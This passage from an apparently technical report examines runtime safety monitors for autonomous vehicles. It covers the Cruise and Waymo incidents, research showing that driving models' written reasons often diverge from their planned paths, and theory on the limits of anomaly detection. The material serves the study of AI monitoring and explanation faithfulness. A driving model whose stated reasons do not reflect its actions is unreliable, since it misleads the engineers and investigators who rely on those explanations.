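Remote-assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact. In later interviews with Cruise, one described seeing the woman flung onto the hood and hearing bumps, and another described seeing the car already pulling over. Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. Quinn Emanuel could not interview these two contractors and found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee understood that night what had happened. An engineer worked it out from the remote-assistance data and told the company at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

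Cruise then spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to learn when the same thing could happen again. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles. At a constant rate within that range, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the problem.

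The recall covered 950 copies of the driving software. To fix the problem, Cruise updated the subsystem that detects collisions, and it states that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall report doesn't mention the map error or the failure to anticipate where the woman would land. Koopman argues that a self-driving system has to cope with map errors because some are inevitable. At the time of the report, Cruise had paused its driverless service and installed the update only in test cars with a human supervisor.

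### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

American school buses tell drivers to stop with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus displaying these signals and to remain stopped. In September 2025, driverless cars operated by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, began slowing or stopping for school buses and then driving past them while the signals were still on.

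Waymo describes the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused the problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

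The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's field monitoring picked it up, but the company only later identified it as the first of a series. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles that already had the fix. The updated software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus.

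NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, based on a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. That incident was also on 22 September and may be the one Waymo's monitoring found. Waymo received 12 citations for events between 25 September and 14 November. None of the events Waymo linked to this fault involved a collision.

### Austin after the software fix

The Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents by January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That month the NTSB, which had also investigated the Tempe crash, opened investigation HWY26FH007 in Austin.

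NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one incident on the morning of 12 January, in clear weather. A bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote-assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

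This car passed a school bus, as others had in the autumn, but the underlying error may have been different. The earlier cars passed buses because the software wrongly prioritized clearing the way. This car stopped and sent the right query, but received a false answer. Fixing the software's priorities would not prevent that. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account doesn't explain why the car needed to send the query.

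Another violation followed on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, which is an inquiry into whether a remedy has worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

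NHTSA has yet to establish why the failures continued. Its query aims, in part, to find the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The NTSB's conclusions may take longer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation depends on a camera or a police officer recording the violation, and schools close for much of the summer. Waymo has also claimed that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of violations in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But Waymo has far fewer cars on Austin's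 roads, so a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group encountered.

### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software classed the water as potentially impassable and slowed the car, but did not stop it. The Washington Times (2026) places the incident in San Antonio and reports that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

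Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles, with software going back to March 2022. According to the report, a car on a faster road may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The report doesn't explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it, or who first realised that the car was in trouble.

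As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of conditions where they are more likely to meet a flooded higher-speed road. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* cites a company statement to the same effect. These limits can prevent another loss without improving how the car judges water, provided that the forecasts and maps identify the right roads. They would help little if a burst water main flooded a street on a dry day. Waymo was still developing the final remedy in May 2026.

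### What was new in each failure

None of the investigators tested a commonsense monitor on these failures, so any claim about what such a monitor could have caught is analysis rather than a finding.

School buses and their signals are common, and the cars had been designed to stop for them. Only the software's response was new, because a routine release had changed it. The camera images were ordinary, so nothing in them would have triggered a distance-based monitor.

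A rule-based check of the car's plan could have caught the autumn failures with one rule, that a car must not move off while a school bus's signals are active. Gilpin took similar rules from the Massachusetts driving handbook. The cars' perception systems could probably have supplied the information the rule needed, since the cars had already slowed or stopped for the buses. The rule would have worked whatever caused the software to move the car, so its author wouldn't have needed to foresee a conflict with the features for priority vehicles.

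The January incident would have been harder for the same monitor. The car had queried the agent about whether the bus's signals were active, and if the monitor had accepted the agent's answer, it would have approved the plan. A second model that checked the camera images might have contradicted the agent, given the daylight, the flashing lights and the two stop arms. The Prolog system described earlier checks a traffic light's label against other drivers' behaviour, but a similar check would have made things worse in Austin, because four human drivers passed the bus before the agent answered and their behaviour supported the wrong conclusion.

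The situation in San Antonio was unusual, but it involved a familiar hazard. Drivers know that floodwater can carry a car away and that its depth is hard to judge from the surface. The car's perception system had detected the most important fact, that the road might be impassable, but this did not make the car stop. A monitor could have determined that the car should stop by applying a general rule that a car should not drive on if it can't tell whether the road ahead will support it.

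The downside of this rule would depend on how often the perception system mistook a puddle for impassable water. Stopping for puddles on a fast road would be dangerous. The monitor by Adejumo and colleagues, which was weakest on missed hazards, would raise an alarm only if its language model predicted that the car should stop or wait. If the model predicted "Slow", the monitor would treat the car's response as correct.

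The Cruise collision involved a new combination of familiar things. The software could recognise pedestrians, cars and crosswalks, but it had no way to represent a person whom another car had thrown into its lane and who was then trapped underneath it. Koopman recounts that Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But he also notes that the car had earlier sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman crossed its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A monitor with that rule could have flagged the acceleration several seconds before anything unusual happened.

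Before the impact, a monitor would have needed to account for the fact that a car can throw a person into the next lane. The software's predicted paths already pointed to a collision, and a camera recorded the collision. After the impact, the monitor would have needed to account for the possibility that someone who was in front of the car just before it hit something, and then disappeared from view, might be under the car.

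The sensor data contained evidence for that second inference, but the software's record of the collision did not. A front wheel had run over something, and a side camera showed the woman's lower legs until the car finally stopped. The software never classified or tracked the legs, and its record placed her at the side. A monitor that used only this record would have received a description that was possible but false, and Gilpin's monitor can't detect that kind of error.

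A monitor that checked the camera images directly would have had a better chance. The car moved off 1.8 seconds after the impact, and the model that Runwal and colleagues tested needs about half a second per check on a powerful graphics card. The monitor would still have had to recognise a pair of legs at the edge of a wide-angle image taken at night.

As the simplest safeguard, the car could have stayed where it was after any impact until a person had looked at the scene. It would not have needed to recognize what had happened. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. But a car that stops in traffic after every minor bump is also a hazard, which Cruise had designed the pullover to avoid.

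Pulling over is a standard example of a fallback after an alarm, but here the car dragged a woman along the road while pulling over. AESOP's planner, which keeps several recovery paths open, would guarantee only that the car reached its chosen stopping place. A monitor therefore has to check the fallback as well as the driving before it.

### Who found the errors, and whether examples prevented a repeat

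In each case the car's software detected something relevant, but people had to recognise the error. Cruise's diagnostics detected a problem with the wheels, and an engineer worked out that the car had dragged someone. Waymo's staff found the first school-bus case during field monitoring, and journalists, police and the school district found others. In San Antonio the software detected the water but failed to identify driving on as a mistake.

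If engineers choose test cases only from events that a car's software flags as unusual, they will miss those in which the software treats its mistake as correct driving. A car that passed a school bus to clear the way may have left nothing in its log to suggest a problem. The cameras on Austin's school buses are a more useful source because they record violations independently of the car. Researchers could run a monitor on Waymo's own recordings of those encounters and count how many it flags. They would also need recordings of cars that waited correctly, to count the false alarms.

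The school-bus failures also show that having examples of an error isn't always enough to fix it. By mid-November 2025, Waymo had a dozen citations to learn from, had identified a cause and had changed the software in every affected car. Most of the incidents in NHTSA's query happened after that. The Cruise and flood remedies are weaker evidence. Cruise had tested its update only in simulation and supervised driving when it filed its report, and Waymo's interim measure keeps cars away from floods instead of improving how they handle them.

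Examples can fall short partly because different errors can lead to the same failure. By replaying its autumn recordings through the new software, Waymo could have confirmed that cars no longer moved off to clear the way, but it would not have learned what happens when a remote agent gives the wrong answer. A better test would keep the required behaviour fixed and vary what goes wrong, such as a false answer from the agent, a truck hiding the stop arm, or perception missing the flashing lights.

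Adejumo and colleagues based some of their generated test scenarios on the flood and on a car passing a school bus. These scenarios are useful for checking whether a monitor handles known incidents. A developer who had adjusted the monitor to pass them would need other scenes, such as a streetcar letting passengers off into the road or a street covered in mud, to find out whether it also handled similar hazards.

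## Whether the monitor's explanation gives the real cause

A monitor can correctly raise an alarm about a street covered in mud but wrongly give a badly parked car as the reason. The wrong reason may do little harm if the car only has to slow down, but it could lead an engineer to look for the wrong fault. A test that checks only the alarms doesn't measure how often the reasons are wrong.

### Four kinds of output

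Engineers offer at least four kinds of output as explanations, and each answers a different question:

| Output | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the rules that fired | Which facts and rules led to this verdict? | A laptop is an object, and objects can't move on their own |
| Name of the faulty module | Which part of the system is probably wrong? | The camera's list of obstacles |
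| Heat map over the image | Which parts of the image affected the output or looked unusual? | A bright patch over a truck |
| Written reasons from a language model | What reason could someone give for this verdict? | The truck is carrying traffic lights that don't apply |

A rule trace shows how the monitor reached its verdict, because the trace and the verdict come from the same computation. But the trace begins with the description the monitor received, so it can't show why perception reported a moving laptop.

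The monitor uses test results to infer which module is faulty, and this inference can be wrong. For example, the diagnostic graph described earlier identifies lidar as the faulty module if the camera and fusion modules both miss the same pedestrian.

Heat maps vary with the method that produces them. In her thesis, Gilpin reviews one method that covers part of an image, runs the network again and records whether the output changes, then repeats this across the image. Other methods use the network's internal numbers. Some emphasise the places where the network responds most strongly, and others the places where a small change would most affect the output. These places can differ, so two methods can produce different maps for the same output.

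Written reasons are the easiest to read but the least closely tied to the verdict. Gilpin describes image-recognition systems that learn from explanations written by people and add a "because" sentence after the network has made its decision. One such system scored well on user trust and explanation quality. Its sentences may often have been correct, but they can't have influenced decisions the network had already made. Many newer models write their reasons first, which allows the reasons to affect the answer but doesn't guarantee that they do.

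### Convincing, true and faithful

Researchers can test whether an explanation convinces people, whether it describes the scene correctly, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it gives the real cause of the result. That result can be the monitor's verdict or the vehicle's error, which may have different causes.

The justification that a hamburger is an animal was false, but it was faithful to the monitor's verdict because the monitor did follow that chain of links. ADE's statement that the Uber car was going too fast for a sudden stop sounds convincing, but the car had room to stop gently. A heat map that marks an unfamiliar Cybertruck can faithfully show what raised the monitor's score and still miss the traffic light on the truck, even though the light is what could mislead a car.

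### What 100 raters judged

Gilpin tested whether her monitor's explanations were convincing. She recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them 40 explanations. Half were about vehicle plans and half about descriptions of scenes, with equal numbers of reasonable and unreasonable verdicts. The participants rated each explanation from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing").

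The mean rating was 3.94, and every explanation averaged above 3.5. Explanations of reasonable verdicts scored slightly higher than those of unreasonable ones, and explanations of scenes slightly higher than those of vehicle plans, but neither difference was statistically significant.

These ratings don't measure correctness. One of the monitor's explanations was that a tree can reasonably hit a car in a storm, because a storm can move a stationary object. A rater could give this the highest rating whether or not a tree had hit a car. Gilpin had written the test descriptions herself, so there was no real scene to compare them with. She also reports no comparison with explanations of wrong verdicts, which would have shown whether the raters could tell good explanations from bad ones. Fewer people would notice a false statement about lidar than one about a familiar subject such as hamburgers.

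Gilpin gives a reason for caution in a later chapter, where she distinguishes interpretability from completeness. An explanation is interpretable if people can understand it, which depends on their knowledge and biases. It is more complete when it describes the system's operation more accurately and lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The two goals conflict. A list of every operation in ResNet, a common image classifier, would be perfectly complete, but people could not understand it because the network performs about ten billion operations on a single image.

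Gilpin repeats a warning from earlier work that human ratings favour simple descriptions, so researchers who rely on these ratings may build systems that are persuasive rather than transparent. She adds that it is "fundamentally unethical" to simplify the description of a complex system to increase trust. The simple version may hide the behaviour that people should worry about. She recommends letting users ask for more detail and judging an explanation method at several levels of detail.

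The same objection applies to her own user study, because it measured only how convincing short explanations were. The ratings are still useful, since people can't check an explanation they don't understand, but the study also needs a test of whether the explanations are complete.

Her definition of completeness suggests testing an explanation by using it to make a prediction. Suppose a car stops beside a billboard, and the explanation is that the perception system classified a printed stop sign as a real one. If that is right, the car should drive on when someone covers the sign, and it will probably stop for a similar sign on a bus shelter. If it stops even with the sign covered, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, even if it sounded convincing.

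### A correct alarm with the wrong reason

A monitor's reasons need checking separately from its alarms, as an example in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* shows. GPT-4o raised an alarm about a truck carrying a traffic light, but it gave the truck's alignment as the reason and described the traffic lights as normal. It had apparently mistaken the truck's cargo for a working signal, which is the error the monitor was supposed to catch.

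In another scene with a traffic light on a truck, GPT-4o didn't mention the light. It classified the truck as correctly parked in a driveway and the scene as normal.

GPT-4o described the stop sign on the billboard as a safety reminder. That description was true of the scene and would convince most drivers, but it led to a missed anomaly.

The paper presents these as examples of failure and doesn't count how often they occurred. GPT-4o flagged 30% of the frames in which a truck carried a traffic light, so the share it flagged for the right reason is at most 30% and may be much lower.

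The responses also do not show what triggered the alarm about the misaligned truck. The truck's position may have triggered it, in which case the reason given was faithful but irrelevant. An experimenter could find out by making two copies of the scene, one with the truck straightened and one with the traffic light removed. If only straightening the truck stopped the alarm, the truck's position was the cause.

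### Editing a driving model's reasons

Researchers have run similar experiments on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into a planned path, often with written reasons. These models drive the car instead of monitoring it, but they use much the same technology as language-model monitors. Their paths are also easy to compare with their stated reasons.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the camera images the same, edited a model's written reasons, and had it plan a new path from the edited text. For example, they changed "nudge left" because of a truck on the right to "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. If the path depended on the reasons, this edit should have changed the path.

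Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, so they also paraphrased the original reasons without changing the meaning. The effect of an edit is then

Δ = *d*(edited) − *d*(paraphrased)

where *d* is the average distance between the new path and the original one. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives Δ as a percentage of that distance, calculated from the published averages. ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.

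| Edit to the reasons | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replaced with meaningless filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Replaced with a decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Rewritten to give a different decision | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negated with a fixed template | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION were affected more by whether there was any meaningful text than by which decision the text gave. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, and even its largest response was about a fifth as large as its response to blanking the cameras.

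Changing the stated reasons may have little effect on the path, which isn't necessarily bad for safety. If someone inserts a false reason to turn right, a model that detects a wall on the right should ignore that reason. But if the path stays the same whatever reasons are given, they don't explain the path.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited reasons matched the paths. For scenes where a model's reason included a planned move to the left or right, they recorded the side on which its path ended. On the scenes used for the table, AutoVLA's path matched the planned direction in 66 of 74 cases. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

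The measure may be too strict for small movements. A car that nudges left on a right-hand bend will still finish to the right of where it started, and the printed Alpamayo examples are nudges. Even so, the results show that an explanation can match the car's path without having much influence on it. AutoVLA's text usually matched its path but had little influence on it, while Alpamayo-1.5's text had more influence despite matching less often. Testing only for agreement would have made AutoVLA's explanations look far more faithful than they were.

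### Changing what the camera shows

In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to remove the object a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadows and reflections. They did this for more than 400 objects across three models. None of the new explanations treated the erased object as present, which is good evidence that the text depended on the images.

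The paths didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described a nudge right because of a truck on the left. With the truck erased, the text changed to a nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed nearly the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) added hazards instead of removing objects. They used an image generator to insert fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles into 66 driving scenes, then checked whether each model's stated reasons and path responded to the hazard. Alpamayo-1.5's reasons responded appropriately in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but both did, with the hazard as the stated cause, in only 4.6%. In one scene, its stated plan was to yield to a cyclist, but it steered without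 slowing down. Another model's stated reasoning called for slowing down, but it sped up.

Foutter and colleagues tried to improve this by training a second model, Pinocchio, to check four parts of an explanation: that the description fits the image, the reason follows from the description, the decision follows from the reason, and the path carries out both the decision and the reason. They then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks as well as for driving accurately.

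On about 20,000 ordinary scenes from Germany, 61.4% of outputs were consistent at every link, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The average path error grew by about 4%. Gemini, a Google model, supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from and also scored the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's tendencies. Its labels did agree with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of a sample.

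The newly trained model's reasons and path both responded to the inserted hazards in 7.6% of cases. Foutter and colleagues describe this as 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate, but with 66 scenes, that is about five scenes compared with three.

They also point out that consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. A model can write a description, a reason and a decision that fit together while computing its path in some other way. A checker like Pinocchio could therefore reject some unfaithful explanations but couldn't confirm that an explanation is faithful.

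Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, studied models trained to write counterfactual reasons, such as that an accident would not have happened without a certain car. In video from just before a collision, they covered the object that caused it, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. A model that had identified the cause should change its decision mainly when the cause is covered, as people did in the same test.

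Most of the models did not change their decisions more often when the cause was missing than when something irrelevant was. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained to write counterfactual reasons, changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was missing, 55% when an irrelevant object was missing and 52% when only background was missing. Without that training, it changed its decision in about 46% of cases in all three conditions.

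The training made the model more cautious. In accident-free videos, it chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases, compared with 25% for the version without counterfactual reasons. A monitor with the same tendency would raise more false alarms and attach a plausible causal explanation to each one. The models in this study had one to seven billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

None of these three studies tested a monitor. The monitor by Adejumo and colleagues raises its alarm by a fixed rule that compares the predicted action with the car's motion, so that part of its explanation is easy to verify. The written reasons for the prediction would still need the same tests, such as erasing the stop sign from the billboard and checking whether both the text and the prediction change.

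### What a car, an engineer and an investigator need

To choose a fallback, a car's planner needs information, in a form it can use, about which detection is doubtful, where the hazard is and which manoeuvres remain safe. In Tempe, it would have needed this at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The explanation must be correct about whatever affects the manoeuvre. If a car acted on GPT-4o's explanation that the truck was misaligned, it might leave the truck more room but still obey the traffic light the truck was carrying. The car has no time to test the explanation by editing images, so its fallback should depend on as little of the explanation as possible. Slowing down while keeping every detected object in view is usually reasonable whether the problem is the truck's position or its cargo.

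An engineer repairing the software needs to know the cause of the vehicle's error, which may differ from the cause of the alarm. A rule trace can show that the monitor rejected a report of a moving mailbox, but the engineer has to find out why the perception system reported one. The engineer has time to replay the recording, remove the suspected cause and see whether the error disappears. Gilpin designed ADE so that people can query its argument to find out what would have changed the conclusion. The answer helps the engineer choose an experiment, but it comes from ADE's rules, so the engineer still has to run the experiment on the perception system.

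Accident investigators need to establish both what happened and what the software registered at the time. An explanation that accurately reports what the software registered is useful even if the software was wrong about the event. The Cruise car, for example, recorded a side impact, which misdescribed the collision but showed why the car moved off again. A language model that receives the images afterwards can write a plausible account without access to the original computation, so the car has to save its inputs, outputs and reasons as it drives.

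Gilpin wants people to be able to challenge a system's explanations in an "adversarial proceeding", such as a lawsuit. The challengers would need the saved data and the exact version of the software to repeat the tests. Without that data and software, a court would have little more evidence than Gilpin's raters did, and the explanation might come from a company with a reason to make it persuasive.

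## How far detection extends to new kinds of error

An engineer who knows why a car failed can give its monitor a rule or training examples for that error. The next error may be different, and the monitor's chance of catching it depends on what is different about it. In rough order of difficulty, it may be:

- A new instance of a known type. The monitor's training data include stop signs on billboards in daylight, and the car comes to one at night in the rain.
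- A new type that breaks a known rule. Perception mislabels a motorcyclist in a red jacket and reports a fire hydrant changing lanes. Nobody foresaw this mistake, but it breaks Gilpin's rule that objects can't move on their own.
- A type that the monitor cannot represent. A ladder has fallen off a van and lies across the lane. The object detector has no phrase for a ladder, so it reports only a road and a van.

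With the ladder, a text-based monitor gets the same description as it would for a clear road with a van on it. Let *d*(*x*) be the description of a scene *x*, and *m* the monitor's verdict on a description. Then

*d*(*x*₁) = *d*(*x*₂) ⇒ *m*(*d*(*x*₁)) = *m*(*d*(*x*₂))

The monitor can flag the ladder only if it also flags every clear road with a van. Adding "ladder" to the vocabulary would solve the problem, but someone would have to anticipate ladders.

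The order also depends on the monitor. A distance-based monitor that uses the camera image might flag the ladder because it looks unusual, but it would probably miss the mislabelled motorcyclist because motorcyclists are common.

### What normal data can teach a monitor

Distance-based monitors need neither rules nor a vocabulary, because they learn from normal data alone. In 2022 Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out when any method of this kind can succeed. The learner receives a sample of normal inputs from a distribution *D*ᵢₙ. Its test inputs then come from a mixture

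(1 − π) *D*ᵢₙ + π *D*ₒᵤₜ

where *D*ₒᵤₜ is the distribution of anomalies and π is their share. The learner gets no sample of anomalies and doesn't know π. All it has besides the normal data is a set of possible pairs (*D*ᵢₙ, *D*ₒᵤₜ), one of which is the true one. In the full problem it must also sort the normal inputs into classes, but the main difficulty arises without that step.

By their definition, detection is learnable if some method approaches the best detector in its family as the normal sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set. If the set contains all possible pairs, detection is not learnable for any family with more than one detector.

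An example with a single number shows why. Suppose a monitor checks objects that perception has labelled as pedestrians, and its only input is their speed. Real pedestrians move at 0 to 3 metres per second, with every speed equally likely. Some of the "pedestrians" are really cyclists, whose speeds are spread evenly between 1.5 and 4.5 metres per second. The monitor raises an alarm above a threshold *c*, somewhere between 1.5 and 3. Its two error rates are then

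false-alarm rate = (3 − *c*)/3  and  miss rate = (*c* − 1.5)/3

The false-alarm rate and the miss rate always add up to 0.5. With *c* = 3, the monitor raises no false alarms but misses half the cyclists. With *c* = 1.5, it catches every cyclist but also flags half the pedestrians.

Which threshold is better depends on π. If 10% of the objects are cyclists, the monitor is wrong about 5% of all objects with *c* = 3 and about 45% with *c* = 1.5. If 90% are cyclists, the two error rates swap. The training data contain only pedestrians and look the same in both cases, so no method can choose correctly in both. Fang and colleagues turn this into a general test based on how error changes with π. Any fixed detector's error is a straight line when plotted against π. When anomalies overlap with normal data, the lowest achievable error can bend, as it does here at π = 0.5, and a detector trained without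 anomalies can't match it at every π.

Errors are rare on the road, so an engineer could assume that π is small and set *c* = 3. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable despite an overlap if the learner knows π in advance. But "learnable" only means that the monitor approaches the best possible detector, which here still misses half the cyclists.

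The example is also an easy case, because the engineer already knows that the mislabelled objects move faster than pedestrians. If perception mislabelled signposts as pedestrians instead, their speed would be zero and no upper limit on speed would catch them. As with SelfOracle, setting a threshold on normal data fixes the false-alarm rate but leaves the recall unknown.

### When errors and normal data do not overlap

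Removing the overlap is not enough to make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many ways a family can divide up a set of points. The proof assumes that some detectors in the family accept infinitely many inputs and that, for each input, at least one detector in the family raises an alarm. Common neural networks have a finite VC dimension. In ordinary supervised learning, where the training data include every class, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a method can learn.

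Garov and Chaudhuri remove the restriction on the family of detectors and relax the definition of learning. Under their "non-uniform" version, the learner may need any amount of data, with no limit set in advance. Detection is still impossible in general, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample. If the nearest recorded pedestrian speeds are 2.1 and 2.3, no one can tell from the data whether 2.2 belongs to a pedestrian or to an error.

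Further assumptions about the distributions can close such gaps:

| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable with enough data? | Limit on the data needed, known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Errors lie more than a distance τ from all normal inputs | Yes | Yes, if the normal inputs have a bounded spread |
| The density of normal inputs, or of errors, varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the normal inputs have a bounded spread |
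| Normal inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| Normal inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri's basic method accepts an input only if no pair of distributions that fits the data could make it an error. If the gap τ is known, this means accepting every input within τ of a training example. The monitor then never misses an error, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the normal region. A gap of 0.2 metres per second would settle whether 2.2 metres per second is an error.

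Fang and colleagues reach a similar result for anomalies that differ clearly from normal images in both content and style, such as photographs of textures in a collection of handwritten digits. When content or style is similar, detection may be unlearnable, and they leave the exact conditions open. Many dangerous driving errors involve such similarity. For example, a printed stop sign looks like a real one, and a man standing at the kerb looks much like a man about to step off it.

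For standard neural networks, they also prove that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel can take only a limited number of values. But a one-megapixel colour image has about three million values with 256 settings each, so there are about 256^3,000,000 possible images. A monitor could in principle memorise all the normal ones, but no fleet could record them all.

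*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random normal input as more normal than a random anomaly. Similar impossibility results hold, even though AUC depends on neither a threshold nor π. The paper recommends designing different detectors for different situations instead of expecting one to work everywhere.

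These are all worst-case results, so they don't imply that a given monitor will fail on real roads. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and the usual benchmarks have convenient properties. Many road scenes may well have these properties. But recordings of normal driving can't confirm that errors lie far from normal inputs, because the recordings contain no errors.

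### What outside knowledge changes

Commonsense knowledge can supply some of the missing assumptions. In the example with pedestrians and cyclists, people know that cyclists ride on wheels, so an engineer can have the monitor check for wheels as well as speed. If the monitor also receives the camera image and can recognise wheels, it can distinguish a slow cyclist from a fast pedestrian, even though their speeds overlap.

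A rule can also reduce the number of possibilities the monitor has to consider. Gilpin's rule about movement does this for every object at once.

Knowledge can't replace evidence missing from the input. A monitor that receives only the speed can't distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian when both move at 2 metres per second. Similarly, the road with the ladder and the clear road have the same description in words. Knowledge can also be wrong, like the links that implied a hamburger is an animal.

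### A robot car that learned to accept new light sequences

Since no set of assumptions will cover every error, several researchers have built monitors that learn from failures. Gilpin's thesis includes an early attempt, in which a small robot car drove past red, yellow and green cones in a laboratory basement. The cones stood for traffic lights, and the monitor had rules for the order of the colours. If a red cone directly followed a green one, the monitor logged the error "red appeared after green".

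A second program then read the log. If the same error had occurred more than once, the program used an existing word-rating tool to score the emotional tone of the error's description. If the tone was neutral or positive, the program added a rule that made this order acceptable. Gilpin reasoned that traffic lights follow different patterns in different places, so a car has to adapt to ones it didn't expect.

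She tested 15 sequences of cones and drove each three times, for 45 runs. Five sequences were normal, five contained errors that the system should treat as exceptions, and five contained repeated errors. The program created new rules only for the repeated errors, as she had intended.

The monitor's existing rules had already caught every error in the test, so all were new instances of a known type. The robot car therefore learned when to stop raising an alarm, but it did not learn to detect any new kind of error.

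Treating repetition as a sign that something is acceptable is also risky. Gilpin warns that a car that often detects emergency vehicles driving through red lights must not learn that it may do the same, and she wants a person to check new rules. The tone score offers little protection, since one of her own examples, "I saw a car run a red light", scored zero, or neutral. After repeated cases of passing stopped school buses, a program like this in a robotaxi fleet could have learned a rule that allowed it.

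The program could build a rule only from an explanation with a linking word such as "before", "after" or "because". It learned nothing from other explanations, however often the error occurred.

### Sorting recorded crashes into types

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, use failures to help a monitor recognise similar ones. Their system selects a few video frames around each failure, and a vision-language model writes a likely cause. A language model then groups these causes into named types, repeats the grouping with reworded instructions, and merges the results into a single list.

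For driving, the researchers used 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses from Nexar, a dashcam company. The cars had human drivers, because the researchers found no public collection of failures by self-driving cars. The resulting types of failure include rear-end collisions, unsafe lane changes, failures to give way at intersections and crashes in poor visibility. The list closely matches one that US government researchers had compiled by hand.

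The researchers then added the list to a runtime monitor's prompt and tested the monitor on 200 Nexar videos and 200 videos from a separate crash collection. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Monitor | Nexar videos | Separate collection |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled crashes | 65.3% | 25.2% |
| Language model that looks for anomalies | 12.3% | 49.7% |
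| Vision-language model without the list | 54.1% | 69.6% |
| Vision-language model with the list | 71.4% | 77.9% |

The list raised the score by 17.3 points on the Nexar videos and by 8.3 points on the others. A monitor that always raised an alarm would score 66.7% on a set in which half the videos showed crashes. The list also lengthened the average warning from 0.47 to 0.61 seconds, still much less than the 2.1 seconds the Uber car in Tempe would have needed to stop.

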